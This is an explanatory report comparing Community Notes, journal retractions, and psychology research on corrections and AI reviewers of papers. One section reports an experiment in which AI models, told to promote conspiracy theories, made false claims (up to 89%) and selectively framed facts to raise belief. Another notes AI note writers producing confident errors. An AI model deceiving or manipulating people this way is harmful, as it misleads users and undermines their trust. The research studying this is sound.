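The study mentioned at the start, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025), followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X published a note on 6,757 of them. To estimate what would have happened without the note, the researchers compared each of those 6,757 posts with a weighted average of posts that had spread in the same way before the note appeared but never received one themselves.

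Notes reduced later reposts by 46% and later likes by 44%. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only 11.6%, because most came before the note appeared. Views fell by 13.5% after the note and 5.5% overall. Notes therefore reduce sharing much more than viewing.

A note's total effect on reposts is the share of reposts still to come when the note appears, multiplied by the reduction after it appears. Slaughter and colleagues report the total effect and the later reduction for four groups of posts, so dividing the first by the second gives the share still to come.

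| Time from post to note | Reposts still to come | Reduction after the note | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | About 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 12–23 hours | About 28% | 44% | 12% |
| 23–47 hours | About 11% | 39% | 4% |
| More than 47 hours | About 2% | 6% | 0.1% |

These posts lost their audience roughly as fast as the imaginary post with a ten-hour half-life. In the slowest group, views after the note were 14% higher than expected and replies were 27% higher, so the notes may have drawn new attention to old posts. But posts that get quick notes may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the overall result.

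Only 17% of the posts in the study received a note. If the rest had equally large audiences, all the notes together prevented about 2% of the reposts. Some of the posts without notes were presumably accurate. X has made the system faster since 2023 and now automatically adds existing notes to other posts with the same image or link, so notes could prevent a larger share of reposts today.

### Notes written by AI

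Since September 2025, X has let AI programs write notes. These notes are labeled as AI-written, and human contributors still decide through their ratings which ones X publishes.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program gets permission to submit notes. Software checks its 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must not be abusive, and another model estimates how helpful raters would find them. None of these tests checks whether the notes are true. After that, the program's daily limit depends on its record with raters. It may submit 50 notes a day if its successful notes, minus those that raters reject, equal a tenth of its notes, and 500 a day if they equal a fifth.

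AI programs wrote 0.2% of new notes in September 2025 and 12.7% in March 2026, according to Purnell. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reports that by May eight AI accounts were writing half of all published notes. In June one AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52%. Miller and colleagues built that system and work for the company that runs X, although they have published the system's code. They report that X was publishing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier.

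#### Speed

Early AI writers were usually slower than people. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months from November 2025. On posts that received both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The AI was at a disadvantage because X shows a post to AI writers only after users have signalled that it may need a note.

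The Community Writer is faster, partly because AI writers with a good record can see posts after fewer such signals. In June 2026, the median post was about three hours old when X opened it to these writers, compared with ten hours for posts on the shortest list, which every AI writer can see. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

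But people still have to rate the notes, and that takes as long as before. Purnell found a median wait of 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones. Adding the three hours before a note is written brings the delay to about nine hours. A post whose views have a ten-hour half-life would still have 54% of them to come, while a typical post would have about 1% left. This is a rough estimate, since medians don't add up exactly and the two figures come from different months.

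AI notes do use raters' time more efficiently. Purnell calculates that contributors gave 304 ratings for every AI note that X published and 908 for every human one. However, there may be fewer raters. Indicator cites research that found fewer note requests, contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after X launched its chatbot Grok.

#### Accuracy

Raters tend to prefer AI notes. In Purnell's data, raters approved 89% of the AI notes that got a verdict and 69% of the human ones. Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by looking at people who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. These people gave both notes the same rating 71% of the time. When their ratings differed, they favored the AI note 54% of the time, which is a small advantage.

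That preference isn't evidence that AI notes contain fewer errors. In Li and Bakker's comparison, raters who disliked a note could choose reasons from a list, and they picked "incorrect" about equally often for AI notes (24%) and human notes (23%). AI notes did better on sources and neutral language but worse on whether the post needed a note, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Li and Bakker's AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

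An AI note can itself be a confident error. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a television clip of a large protest in Boston in October 2025. An AI writer proposed a note that wrongly said the video was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. US senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. The AI writer eventually corrected itself. CJR also found AI drafts that appeared not to reflect Donald Trump's return to the presidency, and raters rejected those too.

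X has also tried having an AI system draft notes and then revise them using contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) report in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the suggestions improved the notes, but that only 1.8% of these collaborative notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% by people alone. A shortage of ratings probably explains much of the gap. The typical collaborative note had five raters, and Miller and colleagues say that a note effectively needs at least ten ratings.

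### A crowd, not a panel of experts

X doesn't require the people who rate notes to be domain experts. Its software measures whether people who usually disagree both find a note helpful, not whether it is true. A note with a wrong detail about chemistry could pass because neither side has a political reason to doubt it, while an accurate note about a divisive politician could fail because one side does. In Purnell's data, X published 5.7% of human-written notes on politics, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes overall. Laprevotte cites simulations in which an organised group of 5–20% of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

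Notes written by the crowd can still be accurate. Medical professionals who examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines judged 97–98% of them accurate, according to research cited by Laprevotte and also by Miller and colleagues. But anyone can find good official sources on vaccines, so the result may not carry over to obscure topics.

Expert knowledge enters notes mostly through the sources they cite. In Purnell's data, every AI note and 88% of human notes included a link. Li and Bakker compared where the links led.

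| Source | AI notes that cite it | Human notes that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Wikipedia | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| BBC | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Snopes (a fact-checking site) | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Posts on X | 4.2% | 18.7% |

Most of these sources are journalists and volunteers who summarise what experts say. Purnell also counted more than 3,500 direct citations of US statistical agencies in notes that disputed a factual claim. Notes that cite Wikipedia depend on its volunteers to keep AI errors out of its articles, and AI note writers that rely on news reports can't do much until a reporter has covered the subject. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) says that human writers do well on breaking news and on niche topics they know deeply. A specialist's own knowledge is most useful in these cases because an AI system has little to look up.

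### Retraction

Before a journal retracts a paper, someone has to report a problem, the editor usually asks the authors to respond, and their university may investigate. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, examined 2,047 retracted biomedical papers and found an average of 33 months from publication to retraction. The average was 24 months for papers published after 2002, but it must be lower partly because the slowest retractions of recent papers had not happened yet.

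Journals can take days or years to retract a faulty paper. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, but only 13 days to retract a 2020 paper on hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. Journals never retract many faulty papers, and they had not yet acted on most papers with invented references.

A delay of 33 months is more than a thousand times as long as the typical delay for a Community Note, but papers also stay in use much longer than posts. If a paper gets half of its citations within seven years, then by the same formula about three-quarters of them are still to come when the retraction appears after 33 months. By that measure, a retraction arrives earlier in a paper's life than a Community Note does in a post's, though it comes far too late for anyone who read about the paper in the news.

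Retractions benefit little from this advantage, because authors who cite retracted papers rarely acknowledge the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 48,134 passages that cited retracted biomedical papers. Of these, 13,252 came after the retraction, and only 722 of those (5.4%) acknowledged it. Authors also wrote about the papers in the same way before and after retraction. Some had probably finished their own papers before the retraction appeared, but that can't explain citations many years later.

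Many authors who cite a retracted paper may not know it was retracted. A researcher who downloaded the paper before its retraction has a copy with no warning on it, and other papers still describe its findings as sound. Checks for invented references don't catch these citations, because the retracted paper exists.

### AI models and retracted papers

Language models learn from the same uncorrected copies. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. In 82%, 84% and 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the paper had not been retracted. When a model correctly identified a retraction, the reasons it gave were often wrong.

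In the same test on 34,070 sound papers, there were 28 false claims of retraction, a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%. But retracted papers are also rare. If 100 papers in a collection of 100,000 had been retracted, a model with these rates would flag 18 of them and about 80 sound papers, so more than four-fifths of its warnings would be wrong.

A model that can't recognise a retracted paper may also repeat what the paper said. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025) tested this by asking ChatGPT 4o-mini ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive. Some of the claims may have been true, since a journal can retract a paper for plagiarism or missing ethical approval, but at least one had been known to be false for more than a decade.

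Both tests used older or smaller models without web search. A current chatbot could find a paper's retraction online, but only if it searches for one, as Thelwall also notes. Without a search, a model has no information about retractions made after its training ended, however capable it is.

### Comparing the two channels

| | Community Notes | Retractions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical delay | 15 to 26 hours after the post | Two to three years after publication |
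| Audience still to come | About 40% of views and 25% of reposts | Possibly most citations |
| Who decides | Volunteers who usually disagree | Editors, sometimes after a university's investigation |
| Where readers see it | Under the post itself | On the journal's website and in some databases |
| Evidence of accuracy | Medical professionals judged 97–98% of vaccine notes accurate | No comparable figure |

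The biggest practical difference between notes on X and retractions is where the correction appears. Everyone who sees a post on X after a note goes up sees the note with it, while a reader of a retracted paper often has to visit the journal's website to learn that anything is wrong. Editors can examine data and question authors, which volunteers on X can't do, so retractions should be better at settling technical disputes, but a retraction doesn't help readers who never hear of it.

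Journals could improve this with little extra work and without speeding up their investigations. Some already use software to catch invented references, and that software could also check each reference against a list of retractions and warn the author before publication. X does something similar when it copies an existing note to another post with the same image. Chatbots could check the same list before summarising a paper.

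## Do people stop relying on an error once it has been corrected?

People who see a correction usually believe the false claim less, but many still partly rely on it. On average, corrections in experiments seem to undo roughly half of an error's effect on belief. Some corrections work much better. In a 2026 study, an AI system talked people into conspiracy theories, often with false evidence. A second conversation that refuted this evidence left them believing the theories less than they had before the first one.

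Everyone in these experiments sees the correction, so the results don't depend on how far or fast corrections spread. They show what happens after people see one, including how strong the continued influence effect is.

### The warehouse fire

Many later studies adapt an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), in which American psychology students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. The fire had apparently started with a short circuit in the wiring of a storage closet. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the experiment in French, and their paper, *I know It's false*, gives the two versions of the story.

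| | Misled group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Message 6 | The closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders | The closet was empty |
| Message 13 | The police say the closet had actually been empty | Two firefighters have left hospital |
| The other 13 messages | The same | The same |

By the end, both groups had read that the closet was empty. They then answered questions that didn't mention the closet, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" Answers that blamed the paint or the gas cylinders counted as using the false information. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the misled group blamed the paint and gas more often.

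Laurent and colleagues tested 44 adults online. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four answers according to how plausible they found them. One answer to each question relied on the paint and gas. The misled group gave those answers an average of 21.7 of the 60 available points, and the comparison group gave them 15.8. Spreading the points evenly would give them 15, so the comparison group hardly favoured them.

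Psychologists usually report such a difference as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Here *d* was 0.69. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the misled group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 69% of the time (the matching numbers are a coincidence). No difference would give 50%. In the original experiment *d* was 1.52, or about 86%. The French version had only 44 people, so its true effect could be anything from very small to large.

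### Why the error persists

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. Without the paint and gas, readers have nothing to explain the explosions and fumes, and they may prefer a wrong cause to none. Another is that people fail to recall the correction when they need it. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, while remembering that the closet was empty takes effort. A third is that readers build a mental picture of the event as they read and only partly update it when the correction arrives. These explanations are compatible, since a gap is one reason readers might not finish updating.

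If gaps in an explanation matter, filling them should reduce people's reliance on the error. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, gave some readers of the fire story a correction and others a correction plus evidence of arson. When participants answered by dividing points, only the correction with arson evidence clearly reduced their use of the false cause. Both corrections reduced it when participants answered in their own words, but the groups of 20 to 30 people were too small to show whether the arson evidence added anything.

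Connor Desai and Reimers then gave the story to people who never read the false message. These people saw only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. They blamed the paint and gas about as often as people who had read both the false message and its correction. Because they had no earlier false account to revise, the researchers suggest that they remembered the words "paint" and "gas" and forgot the context.

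Laurent and colleagues point out that the same result could mean the correction had worked perfectly, bringing the misled group down to the level of people who were never misled. To settle this, the experiment would have needed a group that never heard about paint or gas.

The best evidence that people don't fully update after a correction comes from *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026). Its 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because a company dumped toxic chemicals, and later that nothing incriminated the company. The accusation came from either a credible journalist or an unreliable blogger, and so did the retraction. Some participants learned how credible each source was just before reading its statement, and others only afterwards.

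The credibility of the sources affected participants' answers only when they knew about the sources in advance. In that case, they held on to an accusation more if the accuser was credible and less if the retractor was credible. Learning about the sources afterwards made no difference, though it should have if people weighed up what they remembered when they answered the final questions. The sources evidently mattered while people were forming their picture of the event.

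Hey and colleagues also measured that picture directly by asking people for their views of the case after the retraction. These views predicted the final answers well, but this is weaker evidence because both sets of questions measured agreement with the accusation. Part of the retractor's influence on the final answers also didn't go through these views, so updating can't be the whole explanation.

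At first, readers believed a source of unknown credibility about as much as a credible journalist. They may believe unlabelled AI text just as readily, though Hey and colleagues didn't test this.

The effect may be weaker for errors that don't explain anything. *Did he or didn't he?*, a study of retracted allegations against people, notes that earlier experiments had mixed results on whether such allegations keep affecting impressions. One possible reason is that they do so only when they fit what else people have heard. Many AI errors concern isolated facts, such as the wrong dissertation title that ChatGPT gave for Adam Kalai. Correcting that error supplies the real title, which leaves no gap in the reader's knowledge. Readers would probably find it harder to stop relying on an invented explanation of how a drug works, because they may have used it to make sense of other facts.

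### How much a correction helps

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues, covers 6,878 people. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, measured how much corrections reduce belief. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, used 32 studies to measure how much of misinformation's effect remains after a correction. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), by Chan and Albarracin, covers only claims about science.

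The table converts their averages into the same kind of percentage as before. The middle column gives the chance that someone who saw a correction believes the falsehood less than someone who saw only the falsehood. The last column gives the chance that someone who saw a correction still believes the falsehood more than someone who never saw it. A perfect correction would score 50% in the last column.

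| Meta-analysis | What the correction achieved | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| *Debunking* | 79–83% | 70–77% |
| Walter and Murphy | 70% | |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | | 53% |
| Chan and Albarracin, science only | 61% | 60% |

The 53% is so close to 50% that Walter and Tukachinsky could barely detect any remaining influence, while *Debunking* found a lot. The two analyses pooled different sets of experiments, and that choice evidently affects the result a great deal.

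The science meta-analysis caused a dispute because its abstract said that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were, on average, not successful. The meta-analysis had averaged how much corrections reduced the effect of misinformation with how much of that effect remained, counting the second as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to evaluating a diet for someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five. Averaging the five pounds lost (+5) with the five still to lose (−5) gives zero, even though the person lost weight. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same criticism and found that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing.

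In their published reply (2025), Chan and Albarracin say they never claimed corrections had no effect, and count only six such papers out of 52 (12%). They say that by "debunking" they meant removing a false belief completely, not just weakening it, and that they combined the two measures partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both. But the separate figures are more useful to anyone deciding whether to write a correction. In Chan and Albarracin's corrected data, *d* was 0.39 for the effect of corrections and 0.34 for the false belief that remained afterward.

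On those figures, corrections removed 0.39 of the error's 0.73 effect, or a little over half. The same calculation for *Debunking* gives between 52% and 64%. The calculation is very rough because the two figures it compares come largely from different experiments. Chan and Albarracin also found signs that some researchers avoid publishing corrections that failed, and that others avoid publishing cases where little of the false belief survived. Simmons warns against quoting any of these averages as if it described a typical correction.

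It also matters whether people already held the belief. Walter and Murphy's results convert to 78% for falsehoods that researchers had made up and 58% for real ones. A hallucinated detail that is new to the reader is more like the made-up falsehoods, so it should be fairly easy to correct. A popular misconception that a chatbot repeats is more like the real ones, since many readers will have believed it for years.

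### What makes a correction work better

Corrections work better when they explain what is wrong. "Simply stating that something is false or providing a brief explanation is largely ineffective," Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a co-author of the meta-analysis *Debunking*, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*. Detailed corrections had larger effects in the meta-analysis, but they were also associated with greater persistence of the falsehood. Researchers may have written longer corrections for more stubborn beliefs, but the averages can't show whether that is the reason. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, still recommends giving a detailed reason.

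Warnings in advance help less than rebuttals afterwards. Walter and Murphy's averages convert to 59% for warnings and 72% for rebuttals. But inoculation, which prepares people for a particular kind of misleading argument before they meet it, reduced the continued influence effect in *Vaccination against misinformation*. The standing notice on many chatbots that they can make mistakes is a much vaguer warning and doesn't identify which statement to doubt.

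*Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports that people believed a correction more when its source seemed to have expertise and integrity. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work best when they come from the source of the falsehood, and less well when that source was credible, when people had heard the falsehood several times, or when time had passed before the correction. That delay is a problem for retractions, which typically take years. A chatbot is well placed to correct its own mistake during a conversation, but it rarely contacts the user later to do so.

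*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that the effect of a correction fades over time, but that simple reminders of the correction made it last significantly longer.

Some popular advice on correcting errors makes little difference. A "truth sandwich" states the truth, then the falsehood, then the truth again. In two experiments with 1,046 people, *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* found it no better than stating the falsehood first and then the facts. Both formats were highly effective, and the second experiment tested people again two weeks later. *You're definitely wrong, maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found that the style of a correction had minimal effect. According to the consensus statement, corrections worked equally well whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or another user, which is encouraging for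 AI-written notes on X.

An expert with ten minutes to write a correction can therefore spend them explaining the mistake rather than worrying about tone and layout, but unfortunately the explanation is the part that takes expert knowledge.

### The backfire effect

For several years, many researchers feared that corrections could make false beliefs stronger. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had people read a news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who also read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. This became known as the backfire effect.

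The illusory truth effect was another reason to think corrections might backfire, since repeating a myth to correct it could make it more believable. Guides for fact-checkers therefore used to recommend mentioning the myth as little as possible.

Later research found little sign of either problem. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people, and no correction backfired. Connor Desai and Reimers cite research showing that corrections work better when they explicitly repeat the falsehood, presumably because readers can then tell what is being corrected.

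Repeating a falsehood to correct it may still do some harm to people who had never heard it, as the responses of readers who saw only the correction in the fire story suggest. This risk hardly matters for a false post with millions of views, but when an AI error is on a page that almost nobody has read, an editor may do better to fix the text without announcing it.

### Does expertise protect?

There is little direct evidence on whether experts stop using a corrected error more readily than other people. Most experiments test students or online volunteers on invented events, such as a fictional fire, in which no one can have expertise. None of the experiments above tested doctors or scientists on a corrected error in their own field.

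The closest evidence concerns general knowledge and education. Chan and Albarracin's 2023 meta-analysis found that corrections worked better on people who were probably already familiar with the issue. A National Communication Association essay on Walter and Murphy's results notes that more educated people tend to accept corrections about health and science more readily, but not corrections about politics. The role of general mental ability is also unclear. *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation* reports that other researchers failed to replicate an earlier link between working memory and resistance to relying on corrected misinformation.

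Expertise may help people abandon a corrected error. A cardiologist who learns that one explanation of a symptom is false can usually think of another, so the correction doesn't leave the symptom unexplained. But experts are also good at seeing why something might be true, and *Debunking* found that false beliefs persisted more when people had come up with their own reasons for them. A specialist who reads an invented finding may do this unprompted by immediately thinking of a mechanism for it.

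Experts' behaviour outside these experiments doesn't answer the question either. The PhD students who checked AI research reports accepted almost every correction, but nobody tested whether the errors affected their thinking a month later. Scientists keep citing retracted papers, but many may not know about the retractions.

The argument over the science meta-analysis could provide a small test. Researchers who cite both the meta-analysis and Butler and colleagues' criticism of it must know about the dispute. If many of them still write that corrections don't work, expertise does little to stop people from relying on an error after it has been corrected.

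### Labels on AI-generated falsehoods

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested warnings about deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos of things that never happened. In two experiments, a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe, and in a third, a fictional vegan influencer seemed to admit eating meat. Some viewers first saw a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others saw a specific warning that this video was one. The table shows how many judged the person guilty because of the video's content. In the control video, background noise hid the confession.

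| | Control video | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, general warning | Deepfake, specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, first experiment | 12% | | | 53% |
| Official, second experiment | 10% | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Influencer | | 88% | | 56% |

In the second experiment, the specific warning removed about half of the video's effect, similar to what an average correction does. Disbelief in the warning can't fully explain the remaining effect. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake, but 54% of them still relied on the video to find Carter guilty.

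That percentage may overstate the effect in real life. Carter is a fictional character, and viewers knew almost nothing else about him. Some may have reasoned that a confession in a story was included for a reason, even if the video is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Warnings also reduced belief in real footage. When viewers saw a real video of the confession with a false deepfake warning, the share who found Carter guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. The general warning lowered ratings of guilt for both real and fake videos, but it didn't make viewers more likely to think the deepfake was fake.

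More forceful warnings don't necessarily work better. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested warnings about fake videos of a witness accusing somebody of a crime, and found that also discrediting the witness did not make the warning more effective.

The wording of a label matters. In two large experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that warning labels on misleading AI-made images made people less likely to believe or share them. But labels that only disclosed the use of AI didn't necessarily make people less likely to engage with a post. The study recommends labels about harm for misleading content. *From AI labels to trust* similarly found that an AI label made videos seem less authentic but didn't directly change trust or intention to share them.

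Automatic AI labels therefore can't replace fact-checking, since somebody has to establish that the content is false before a label can say so.

### When an AI argues for or against a false belief

AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence to try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still as low two months later. The AI could answer each person's own reasons in detail, which a fact-check written for everybody can't do.

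Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the same method works for falsehoods. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. The AI was free to lie in all but one experiment.

| Model | Change in belief after arguing for | Change after arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
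|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Unless the instructions required accuracy, these models were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at reducing them. The exception was GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to increase it.

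The AI could mislead people without making many false claims. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most, though its share of false claims was about half that of Gemini or Grok. In the standard GPT-4o experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points. The model chose suggestive facts and left out context. An expert who checked each sentence separately would have approved most of them and missed the misleading conclusion.

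After talking with an AI that promoted a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant began 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, was 99% sure after GPT-4o argued for it, and was 10% sure after the correction.

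These corrections had most of the advantages that earlier research identified. They were detailed and immediate, and they came from the same kind of source as the falsehood. They also filled a gap by explaining why participants had just heard such convincing evidence. But right after the correction, Costello and colleagues asked participants directly what they believed. The continued influence effect usually shows up in answers to indirect questions, such as what caused the explosions, so some of it could have gone undetected.

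The conversations also affected what people were willing to post. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for a theory, that share rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model. If people behave the same way on real social media, many who privately believe an AI's falsehood won't pass it on.

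These experiments are an imperfect guide to ordinary AI errors. The researchers told the AI to persuade, and it could spend a whole conversation defending one falsehood. A hallucinated date in a long answer comes with much less supporting argument, so it should be less convincing and probably easier to correct. But people are also less likely to notice it and correct it.

Thoroughly undoing the effect of an error takes a lot of individual attention. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes an experiment with a chatbot that made false statements about health and nutrition. At the end, the researchers told every participant which statements were wrong, explained the facts, provided teaching materials and offered to answer questions. Experts can't do this for everyone who reads an AI error, though an AI system could do much of it cheaply.

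*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI lowered participants' belief in the false claims they discussed but did not lastingly improve their ability to tell true claims from false ones. This suggests that each new error would need its own correction.

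## Can machines do the checking?

Machines can do much of the checking, but people still have to decide what to do with the results. AI reviewers comment on research papers for under a dollar per paper, and experts often rate their comments as highly as those of human reviewers. But when researchers planted errors in papers, the best AI reviewers missed more than a third of them and the worst missed over four-fifths. A proof checker such as Lean catches every gap in the logic of a formal proof, but it can't check whether the proof establishes what its author meant to prove.

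Curl's maintainers and the volunteers who rate Community Notes already work with AI checkers, and the students in the DeepFact experiment became more accurate by judging an AI checker's evidence. In all of these cases, people made the final decision. AI checkers would save experts far more work if nobody had to repeat the checkers' work.

### AI reviews against paid experts

The most favourable result for AI reviewers comes from King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). They collected 134 expert reviews of 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside specialists to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. The reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each draft twice, once with the experts' instructions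 and once with web search and a prompt written for the task.

GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the human and AI reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87–100% of pairs, depending on the measure. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. Three former journal editors also compared ten of the pairs without knowing that AI had written one review in each. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

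Most of these measures show which review seems more useful to a reader. GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking without seeing the manuscript, so it couldn't check whether either review had found the draft's real mistakes. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 was later given the manuscript as well, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. The AI reviews also kept their lead when King and Worthington compared reviews of similar length or had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

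Those checks make it unlikely that GPT-5.5 just favoured long or polished text. They don't rule out that the reviewer and the main judge, both language models, tend to overlook the same kinds of flaw. If they do, GPT-5.5 wouldn't penalise Claude for missing such a flaw, and might not give a human credit for finding it.

The editors' votes are a partial safeguard, but 30 judgments of ten pairs is a small sample. In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) objects that editors who haven't read a paper as closely as its reviewers can't judge how deep a review goes. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays a similar criticism, that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects. Erz still finds AI excellent at reviewing papers and uses it on drafts before showing them to colleagues.

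King and Worthington's rate of incorrect claims is their closest measure to a false-alarm rate. They didn't plant errors, so they have no matching figure for the share of errors caught. They also say they didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

### Two medical journals

Smaller comparisons at two medical journals had opposite results. On 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, according to King and Worthington's summary of the research. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

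AI did better at a cardiology journal. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 AI reviews of 40 manuscripts with 77 human reviews written for the journal. The researchers put all the reviews into one template to disguise who had written them, and two editors scored each from 0 to 2 on seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. But the qualities included politeness, balance and a clear recommendation, all of which a review can have while being wrong about the paper.

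Zancanaro and colleagues mainly tested whether reviewers agreed with the journal's final decision. The AI's verdict matched it for 27 of 40 manuscripts (68%), and the human reviewers' majority verdict matched it for 23 of 32 (72%), excluding ties. The journal had accepted half of the manuscripts, so guessing would be right about half the time. The human reviewers had an advantage because the editors normally read their reviews before deciding, whereas the AI had no influence on the decision.

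Neither percentage measures how well reviewers find errors. All 20 rejected manuscripts eventually appeared in print too, so the journal's decision is only a rough guide to whether a paper was sound.

### Forty-five scientists rate each criticism

A review can contain both good and bad points, so it helps to rate each one separately. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists do this for 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists, who worked in the same subfields as the papers, judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether it was backed by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

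| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer but raised more important issues. Human reviewers could write as many criticisms as they liked, but the AI reviewers could write at most five per paper, which probably helped them avoid trivial ones. No human reviewer had raised about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and 82% of those were correct. An editor who added an AI reviewer would therefore learn something new about many papers.

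The AI reviewers often made mistakes that a specialist wouldn't. They failed to recognize a subfield's standard methods, lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, and treated minor issues as serious.

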